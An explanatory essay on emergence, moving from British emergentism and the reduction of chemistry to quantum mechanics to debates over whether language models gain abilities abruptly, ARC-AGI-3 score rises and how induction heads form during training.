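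In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information, relying heavily on X-ray images by Rosalind Franklin and others. Its two strands wind around each other, and each carries a sequence of four chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, T, G and C. Because of their shapes and the weak bonds they can form, A pairs with T and G pairs with C, so a strand that reads ATGC sits opposite one that reads TACG. If the strands separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner, producing two copies of the original molecule.

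Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested this idea in 1958. They grew bacteria for many generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made the bacteria's DNA denser than usual, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. After one round of copying, all the DNA had an intermediate density. After two rounds, half of it was intermediate and half was light. This is expected if every new molecule keeps one old strand and gains one new one. If the old molecule had stayed intact and the cell had made a completely new copy, the first round would have produced some heavy DNA and some light DNA, with nothing in between.

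Also in 1958, Arthur Kornberg and his colleagues reported making DNA outside a cell. They mixed DNA's four building blocks with existing DNA and an enzyme extracted from bacteria, and the enzyme built new DNA using the existing DNA as a template. This experiment bears most directly on Broad's claim because the copying happened with nothing alive in the test tube.

Copying DNA is only one part of reproduction. A cell also has to make proteins, grow and divide, and biologists took much longer to work out how. They also didn't deduce reproduction from chemistry before seeing it, but started with living things and worked backwards, as Broad had said they would need to in practice. But his claim was about what could be deduced in theory, and the DNA experiments make it very hard to believe that copying requires a law found only in living bodies.

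These discoveries were made about thirty years after Broad's lectures. They are evidence against his suggestion about reproduction, but they came too late to explain why philosophers turned away from emergentism.

### The philosophical attack

McLaughlin's paper had more than 900 citations by 2024, and most philosophers who write about emergence accept the history it gives. In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025) argue that this history is mostly wrong. They say emergentism declined because of philosophical objections that philosophers had raised from the start.

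One attack on British emergentism was a dilemma that Hilbert and Sartenaer credit to the American philosopher Stephen Pepper, writing in 1926. Emergentists say that the properties of silver chloride depend on its atoms but are also autonomous from them. If the atoms and their arrangement fix everything the compound does, the emergent properties seem to add nothing, and emergentism is just ordinary materialism. If the properties do something that the atoms and their arrangement don't account for, they seem to be something extra, which brings emergentism close to dualism. Pepper thought there was no stable position between the two, and he chose materialism. Hilbert and Sartenaer see the same dilemma in the work of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued from 1989 onwards that if physical causes are enough to produce an action, a separate mental cause is redundant.

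An emergentist could answer Pepper by appealing to configurational forces. Suppose that, by a law of nature, silver and chlorine atoms exert a new force when they are in a certain arrangement. The force depends on the atoms, because it appears always and only when they are in that arrangement. It is also autonomous, because no law about simpler arrangements implies it. The compound contains only atoms, with no added ingredient. There is no good evidence that such forces exist, but that is an empirical objection, and Pepper's was meant to be logical.

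Charles Baylis and others attacked Broad's test of deducibility. According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, they objected that Broad thought people could work out how billiard balls will move without relying on experience, but had to learn the laws of chemistry by observation. The critics saw no reason why the two kinds of law should differ.

This objection seems to misread Broad, who held that both kinds of law come from observation and differ in how widely they apply. McLaughlin finds a similar mistake in a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. They objected that an object's weight would count as emergent on Broad's test, because we know only from experience that the weights of parts add up. But Broad explicitly allowed such facts in a deduction.

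Other critics complained that the emergentists gave no reason to believe their view. Hilbert and Sartenaer consider this the view's worst defect and list Bertrand Russell among those who pointed it out. (The biologist E. S. Russell had argued in 1926 that emergentism collapses into materialism.) Alexander's advice to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety" was easy to criticize on these grounds, as was Lloyd Morgan's remark that the right attitude to them was to "bow the head". The charge is less fair to Broad, who left the question about chemistry to scientists.

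The critics had the support of logical empiricism, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and became one of the dominant schools of philosophy in the English-speaking world. Its members, such as Rudolf Carnap, wanted philosophers to analyse the language of science and to stop making claims that no observation could test. Many also expected the sciences to form a single unified system. Emergentists instead described a world of separate levels with laws that nobody could explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer write that anyone who expressed sympathy for emergentism between the 1930s and the 1960s could expect other philosophers to mock them. They also note that interest in emergence revived in the 1960s and 1970s, just as logical empiricism was losing its influence.

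The timing supports Hilbert and Sartenaer's account. Philosophers were calling emergence incoherent by 1924, and Pepper published a year before Heitler and London. Hilbert and Sartenaer also say the critics were right, but their evidence for this is weaker. Bad arguments can also make a view lose support, and at least some of the arguments against Broad were bad.

### How quantum physicists saw emergence

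If quantum mechanics had refuted emergentism in the 1920s, someone at the time should have noticed. Hilbert and Sartenaer searched for writers who said so and found none from that period. McLaughlin cites Ernest Nagel and Herbert Feigl in support of his view, but these sources date from 1952 and 1958, and he discovered them only after he had essentially finished his paper. Nagel says that quantum theory can explain the thermal properties of solids as sums of the properties of their parts, which older physics could not do. This shows how a new theory can make a property stop looking emergent, but Nagel does not say that philosophers abandoned emergentism for this reason.

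Many people in the 1920s and 1930s thought quantum theory supported emergence. In 1926 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler told a congress of philosophers at Harvard that quantum theory was one of several theories that provided evidence for "the fact of emergence". Five years later Jan Smuts, the South African statesman who coined the word "holism", told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that an electron inside an atom is no longer a distinct electron.

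Some of the physicists agreed. Bohr's idea of complementarity was that physicists need to describe an electron both as a wave and as a particle, but can never apply both descriptions at once. He extended this idea to living things, writing in a 1933 article that biologists should treat the existence of life as "an elementary fact that cannot be explained". Pascual Jordan, another founder of quantum mechanics, went further than the emergentists, thinking the theory supported the existence of souls or entelechies. Even McLaughlin mentions in a note that, after developing his equation, Schrödinger is said to have encouraged the vitalist Hans Driesch for a while.

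This is good evidence that physicists and philosophers did not immediately see quantum mechanics as a refutation. It is less relevant to chemistry, because Bohr and Jordan were mostly speculating about life and mind. Hilbert and Sartenaer say that the great figures of the quantum revolution mostly shared this opposition to reductionism, but Paul Dirac was an exception. He wrote in 1929 that physicists now completely knew the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry".

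Hilbert and Sartenaer have the better case on the historical question. Philosophers were already hostile to emergentism before anyone had explained a chemical bond, and their objections were what people wrote about at the time. Quantum chemistry may also have weakened emergentism by taking away its best examples, but nobody has documented this. McLaughlin's case is stronger on whether the emergentists were right. Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergence, and after 1927 it became one of the hardest to defend.

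### Is chemistry fully reduced to physics?

Some philosophers of chemistry still defend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* distinguishes two questions they discuss. One is whether scientists can derive chemical theories from quantum mechanics, at least in principle. The other is whether molecules and their properties are anything over and above the particles physicists study.

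The philosopher Eric Scerri doubts McLaughlin's claim that quantum mechanics dealt emergentism a death blow. As Manafu (2015) reports in *A Novel Approach to Emergence in Chemistry*, Scerri argues that theories of bonding still do not allow chemists to predict the properties of compounds from those of their components, except in the simplest cases. But he thinks this failure may be due to the limits of current theories and computers, so he leaves open whether anything in chemistry is emergent in Broad's sense.

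Robin Hendry goes further and defends strong emergence, with molecular structure as his main example. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Because their molecules contain the same nuclei and electrons, the complete Hamiltonian for an isolated molecule is the same for both, so the Hamiltonian alone does not determine which substance it describes.

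In practice, chemists use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, so chemists treat them as fixed, as Heitler and London did. They then calculate only how the electrons behave around them. Hendry argues that fixing the nuclei puts the molecule's structure in "by hand". He thinks the structure of the whole molecule constrains how its parts move, and that the complete quantum description of those parts does not explain why. He regards this as downward causation, in which a whole affects its parts.

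Reductionists reply that the approximation is only a convenience. Chemists can calculate the energy for many positions of the nuclei and look for the arrangements with the lowest energy. Ethanol and dimethyl ether appear as two separate valleys, and a molecule in one valley normally stays there because crossing to the other takes a lot of energy. On this view, the molecule's history explains which valley it is in, and therefore which substance it is.

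Hendry responds that fixing the nuclei changes the problem. Exact solutions for an isolated molecule can be superpositions, states that combine several structures. They also have a symmetry that real molecules lack. Fixing the nuclei removes this symmetry, so Hendry denies that the approximation is just an easier way to reach the exact answer.

Scerri replies that molecules are never really isolated. They constantly interact with their surroundings, and this process, called decoherence, quickly makes superpositions of different structures unobservable. However, Manafu points out that decoherence does not explain why a molecule ends up with one particular structure. This is a version of the measurement problem, the puzzle of why quantum systems have definite properties when people observe them. Physicists disagree about how to solve it.

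Alex Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argued in 2020 that the problem of molecular structure is the same as the measurement problem. Each of the main realist solutions to the measurement problem would also explain why molecules have definite structures, and none of them requires a special law of chemistry. If they are right, the reduction has a real gap, but the gap is in physicists' understanding of quantum mechanics in general. Seifert adds in *The strong emergence of molecular structure* (2020) that a gap is not enough to support Hendry's position, because even if the quantum description does not determine what a molecule will do next, it does not follow that the molecule's chemical structure does.

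Work on very different systems gives reductionists some encouragement. *Artificial versus Natural Atoms* (Yannouleas, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on small groups of electrons and other particles in man-made traps. When the particles repel one another strongly enough, they form geometric arrangements like tiny crystals. These arrangements follow from Schrödinger's equation, although few people expected them from an equation that describes matter as waves. Exact solutions can look symmetrical and still contain such an arrangement, hidden in how the particles' positions relate to one another. Yannouleas calls this weak emergence and counts it in favour of reductionism. The equation can therefore produce structure that nobody put into it, but this does not explain why a particular molecule is ethanol and not dimethyl ether.

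In *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, Hendry argues that the scientific evidence for strong emergence is at least as good as the evidence for reductionism, but he does not argue that reductionism is false. His conclusion is hard to accept for chemical bonds, since calculations without any special chemical law have worked so well for small molecules. It is more plausible for molecular structure, where the answer depends on how physicists eventually interpret quantum mechanics.

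### What chemists still cannot calculate

Even if the reduction of chemistry to physics is complete in principle, it has not made chemistry a matter of calculation. Dirac said that the laws were known, but added in the same sentence that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He recommended that scientists look for good approximations.

The difficulty is that electrons repel one another, so nobody can work out where one electron is likely to be without considering all the others. The wavefunction has to cover every combination of positions, and each electron adds three coordinates. Suppose a chemist stores the wavefunction on a very coarse grid with only ten values for each coordinate. For *N* electrons the grid has 10³ᴺ points:

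- A hydrogen molecule has 2 electrons and needs a million points.
- A water molecule has 10 electrons and needs 10³⁰ points.
- One silver atom and one chlorine atom have 64 electrons between them and need 10¹⁹² points. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Chemists have better methods than a grid, but the exact versions have the same problem. In one method, they choose a limited set of orbitals, each describing where a single electron might be, and consider every way of distributing the electrons among them. With 24 orbitals, there are about 1.8 billion ways to place the 10 electrons of a water molecule, five with each spin. Doubling the system to two molecules and 48 orbitals raises the number to about 4 × 10¹⁹, multiplying the work by more than twenty billion.

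This was a practical concern from the beginning. *Between Accuracy and Manageability*, a history of early quantum chemistry, describes how calculations became more laborious as researchers tried to match experiments more closely and moved on to larger molecules. The researchers made progress through human labour, better computers and mathematical ingenuity.

Chemists use approximations to make the calculations manageable. The Hartree–Fock method treats each electron as if it responded only to the average effect of the others. Coupled cluster theory is more accurate and corrects for how electrons avoid one another, but its most popular form takes about 128 times as much computation for a molecule twice as large. Density functional theory replaces the full wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, which has only three coordinates however many electrons there are. In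 principle this loses nothing, but the exact formula that connects the density to the energy is unknown. Chemists therefore use approximate formulas, some with numbers fitted to experimental data, and compare the results with measurements to learn when the formulas are reliable.

For small molecules, chemists can often use these methods to calculate the energy of a bond about as accurately as they can measure it. But small errors in energy can cause large errors in other predictions, such as how fast a reaction will go. At room temperature, the speed of a reaction changes about tenfold if the energy barrier that the molecules must cross changes by 0.06 eV, which is little more than one per cent of the energy of the bond in a hydrogen molecule.

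Broad had dismissed the mathematical difficulties as "a trivial qualification" because he was interested in what an archangel could deduce. He also remarked that chemists had to act as if compounds had emergent properties, whether or not they really did. This is still partly true. Chemists use calculations to decide which compounds are worth making and to explain what they observe, but they usually have to make a compound and test it to be sure of its properties.

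The HIV drug ritonavir is an example. Its molecule has 384 electrons, and a crystal of the drug contains an enormous number of these molecules. The manufacturer, Abbott, began selling it in 1996 and knew of only one crystal form. In 1998 a second form, which nobody had predicted, appeared in the factory. Abbott discovered it only when batches of capsules failed a routine test. The new form was more stable and much less soluble, so the capsules no longer dissolved properly, and Abbott had to withdraw them and develop a new formulation.

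## Do language models gain abilities suddenly, or do the tests make it look that way?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear only in larger language models and can't be predicted from the scores of smaller ones. This would put AI developers in a similar position to chemists, who sometimes learn what a compound does only by making it. A year later, three researchers at Stanford replied that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from how people had scored the tests. Their reply holds up well for arithmetic and other tasks where a model has to get a long answer exactly right, but less well for multiple-choice exams.

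### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly collected results that other researchers had published. The main model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Models in the same family have nearly the same design but different sizes. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question without training the model further.

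For each test, the table gives the smallest model in one family that scored clearly above chance.

| Test | Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | Add and subtract | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit arithmetic | Add and subtract | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
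| TruthfulQA | Answer truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold differed between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to score above chance at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA did so only at 68 billion, with about five times as much compute.

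The Word in Context test illustrates why Wei and colleagues distrusted extrapolation. The largest GPT-3 model, given one solved example, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its one-directional design was at fault and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept that design but beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

The arithmetic problems came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Scores jumped on 67 of them, about a third, rose smoothly on 58 and stayed at chance for every model on 45. The other 40 fit none of these patterns, in some cases because they had too few questions. Mathematical tasks jumped less often than most, which surprised Wei and colleagues because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples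 of jumps.

Some of the jumps are based on very few models. Gopher's two largest versions have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger one used 43 times as much training compute. For Chinchilla's two largest versions, the difference in compute is 66-fold. Gopher's leap on MMLU therefore comes from comparing two models, and nobody knows what a version with 50 billion parameters would have scored.

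Factors other than compute also mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had used more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data or from details of its design.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed a simple explanation. They suppose that a model's average loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

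loss = (*N* / *c*)ᵅ

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so larger models have a lower loss. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the model's chance of getting one token right is

*p* = exp(−loss)

If the answer has *n* tokens and the tester gives credit only when all of them are right, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ *p*ⁿ

The next table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

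| Chance of getting each token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 makes three fifths fewer errors but still gets only about one answer in nine completely right. Most of the rise in exact-match accuracy comes later, when few errors are left to remove.

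Suppose that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute and that the smallest model has *p* = 0.5. Five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, would score 0.1, 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent. The curve is steep, but it shows a break only when intermediate models are missing. For example, a gap as wide as the one between Gopher's two largest versions would take the score from 3 per cent to about 33 per cent in a single step.

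The formula assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but say that the approximation still resembles the published jumps. The dependence of later tokens on earlier ones causes little trouble, because *p* can stand for the model's chance of getting a token right after getting all the earlier ones right. When a model samples an answer one token at a time, its chance of getting the whole answer right is exactly the product of these chances.

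Differences between questions matter more. Suppose a model has *p* = 0.99 on half of the questions and *p* = 0.81 on the other half. The average is 0.9, but the model will get about 51 per cent of the answers completely right, compared with 35 per cent in the table. When questions vary a lot in difficulty, exact-match accuracy starts to rise earlier and climbs more gradually than the formula predicts.

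Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model with *p* = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right. On a test with 100 questions, it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot do the task at all. On a test with 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. One of the jumps that Wei and colleagues report was on a BIG-bench task with only 32 questions about logical arguments.

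### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two of the tasks that had made emergent abilities famous. They asked GPT-3 models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, as it had in earlier work.

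They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct answer is 9134 and each digit is a token, then 9135 has a distance of one and 2750 has a distance of four. Exact match scores both answers as zero. For answers of fixed length, the expected distance is roughly *n*(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as *p* rises. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

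They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as the formula predicts.

This is strong evidence that GPT-3 did not suddenly learn arithmetic at 13 billion or 175 billion parameters. The small models' answers were already partly right, but exact-match scoring gave them no credit. The evidence is limited because only four models were available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. So few points give limited support for either a smooth curve or a jump.

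### BIG-bench, metric by metric

Schaeffer and colleagues could not run most of the other models, so they analysed published BIG-bench scores. They reasoned that if large models really gain an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable way of scoring the task.

To find possible jumps, they used a measure from the original BIG-bench paper:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

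A step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. Suppose five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50. The typical step is 1, so the emergence score is 50. If they score 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50, the total gain is the same, but the typical step is 12.5, so the emergence score is 4.

Schaeffer and colleagues found high emergence scores on at most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench tasks mainly use. They also looked at a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, and found that more than 92 per cent of them occurred on two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

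The figure of 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because these are also two of the most common ways to score a language model. A better test is to score the same task differently and see whether the jump goes away. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

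Wei and colleagues had already tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks where the model writes out an answer, and they still found jumps. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which count words or phrases shared with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and one version of ROUGE are sharp metrics despite giving partial credit. In their simulations, a slight rise in the error rate per token made both scores drop steeply.

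They also point out that some apparent jumps would turn up by chance because there were so many results to search. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results from about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations.

### Making vision models jump

If the choice of metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to create one in models where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt abilities in them.

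Their first example was a family of small autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the score stayed near zero for small networks and then rose sharply for larger ones.

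They got similar results with two kinds of image classifier. Transformers that labeled handwritten characters improved gradually with size when each character was scored separately, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to label three characters correctly to get any credit. Networks that read handwritten digits did the same when they had to get up to five digits right at once.

These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the models. They cannot show that every published jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities may arise abruptly, and that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

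### When only complete success counts

One reply to the critique is that exact match is often the right way to score a task. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from the model.

The formula for exact match also applies to tasks with several steps, if one failed step makes the whole task fail. When a model's reliability on each step rises from 0.8 to 0.99, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11 to 90 per cent. Longer tasks are even more sensitive to the reliability of each step. With 100 steps, a reliability of 0.95 gives a success rate of 0.6 per cent, 0.99 gives 37 per cent and 0.999 gives 90 per cent.

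The sudden gain in what people can do with the model is then real, and the success rate on the whole task matters to anyone concerned about a dangerous task. But that rate can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model, because slightly better performance on every step is enough to cause the rise.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Multiple-choice tests are a harder case for the critique because the answer is a single letter, not a long string of tokens that must all be right. The grade on any one question flips from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the model's top choice. But MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and if their grades flipped at many different model sizes, the average would rise smoothly. The average can stay flat and then climb only if many questions start flipping at about the same model size.

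Wei and colleagues had noticed something like this on three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Even among small models, the loss on the correct option fell steadily with scale, but so did the loss on the wrong options, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses began to separate only at the scale where accuracy rose sharply. Below that scale, larger models gave higher probabilities to right and wrong options alike, so they were no better at telling them apart.

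Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied this more systematically. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokens and the same design. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size.

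A small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

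Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold.

Du and colleagues explain why this may not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' Brier score results, although it seems to. Two models that ignore the question completely can serve as an example.

- The first always gives option A a probability of 1. It is right a quarter of the time, with an error of 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, with an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Its average Brier score is 1.5.
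- The second gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25. Its Brier score is always 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Lower is better, so the second model's score is twice as good, although it is no better at picking the right answer. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

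Du and colleagues applied this to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had re-scored. They assume that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly good for the smallest model. On that assumption, only the largest LaMDA model did better on these tasks than assigning every option equal probability. The smooth curves would then partly show small models getting closer to chance, and the jump in ability would remain.

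This is the best evidence that some abilities have a real threshold, but it has limits. Du and colleagues did not use continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, where scoring by exact match could explain part of the pattern. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they divided it into tokens, so it does not carry over to other models. Scores also climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold, so the curve bends from flat to rising, which is less abrupt than the leaps in the 2022 graphs. Explaining the bend requires looking at what happens inside the models.

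Their results also count against defining emergent abilities by model size, as Wei and colleagues did, because size affected performance in these experiments only through its effect on the pretraining loss. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

### Finding a smooth curve afterwards

Wei and colleagues claimed that emergent abilities appear sharply and that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. A metric that shows smooth improvement undermines the first claim. It undermines the second only if someone can choose the metric in advance and use it to predict how well a model that does not yet exist will perform.

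Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted their test results, but only for how the outputs of existing models would look under a different score. Wei and colleagues had seen loss improve smoothly on six BIG-bench tasks while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they said this did not let them predict the scale at which those scores would rise sharply.

Forecasting task performance from a smooth measure is also difficult, because the formula that turns steady progress into a jump magnifies small errors. Suppose a developer expects the next model to get each token right with probability 0.99, and the true figure is 0.995. The developer would forecast a 37 per cent chance of getting a 100-token answer entirely right, but the actual chance would be 61 per cent.

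### Re-scoring and strong emergence

Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The quote seems to reject strong emergence, which his experiments didn't test. They compared small models with large ones, not a model with its own parts.

Exact match and edit distance are two ways of scoring the same outputs, so switching from one to the other can make a jump in scores disappear without changing the relation between those outputs and the model's parameters. The critique therefore gives no reason to accept or reject strong emergence in language models.

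### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The models in this debate are now several years old, but large jumps still happen. The 45 BIG-bench tasks on which no model beat chance in 2022 included the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. Its latest successor, ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of simple games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Members of the public can solve all of the games, but when the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent.

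Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give 7.8 per cent as the best verified result in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 per cent in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 100 per cent in a different setup.

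| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scoring exaggerates the rise. Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level depends on the square of the player's efficiency:

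level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many scores 4 per cent. Later levels also count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as a person, scores 40 per cent.

But the metric cannot account for the whole rise. The testers stop a run when the model has used five times as many actions as a typical person, so a completed level scores at least about 4 per cent of its full value. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent in total, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted as they are in the score. ARC Prize observed that once a model works out the rules of a new game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models to solve the games but waste many actions.

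The rise in scores from 0.5 to 70 per cent in eight months is good evidence that AI abilities can improve very fast. It is weak evidence about scaling, because the models in the table differ in much more than size. They come from two companies that used different data and post-training. The scores are also ordered by date, with no figures for training compute.

The setup also makes an enormous difference. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only what it writes down for itself. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. This was enough to take GPT-6 Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Even within the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for. Others found similar effects:

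- In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6's gain to retaining its reasoning and condensing old context. The Decoder explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action.
- Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. This brought Claude models to 99 per cent on the easier public games, with no change to their parameters.
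- In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent.

Practice may have contributed too. The foundation believes that developers' models had learned from material resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended this. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned the colour code. Developers have had examples of ARC-AGI-3 games since March.

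To find out whether skill at these games appears abruptly, in Wei and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to train models that differ only in scale, without wide gaps in scale between them, and test them all in the same setup.

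## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Scoring a model's answers differently can show that it was improving all along, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out what was improving. Anyone who has a model can read its parameters, and some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a model's parameters implement.

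Researchers have explained a few abrupt abilities in this way, all of them simple. Most of this work follows one model through training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The two approaches are related because larger models tend to acquire an ability earlier in training, and a small model may finish training before acquiring it.

### How a model learns to copy

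An attention head is a component of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. For each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights are its attention pattern. It passes on information from the tokens with the highest weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

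1. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token just before it. The "D" that begins "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", an "induction head" in a later layer gives most of its weight to tokens that followed an earlier "Mrs", and so to the "D".
3. The induction head then makes "D" more probable as the next token.

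The same two heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, so they have not just memorised common phrases. A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which indicates how well a model uses earlier text to predict later tokens. The difference was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and hardly changed afterwards. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. None of this happened in the one-layer model.

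The models even got worse at some predictions. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became less likely to predict "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

Two changes that occur together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the design so that every head could use information about the previous token without a second head to supply it. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads after training removed almost all of this ability.

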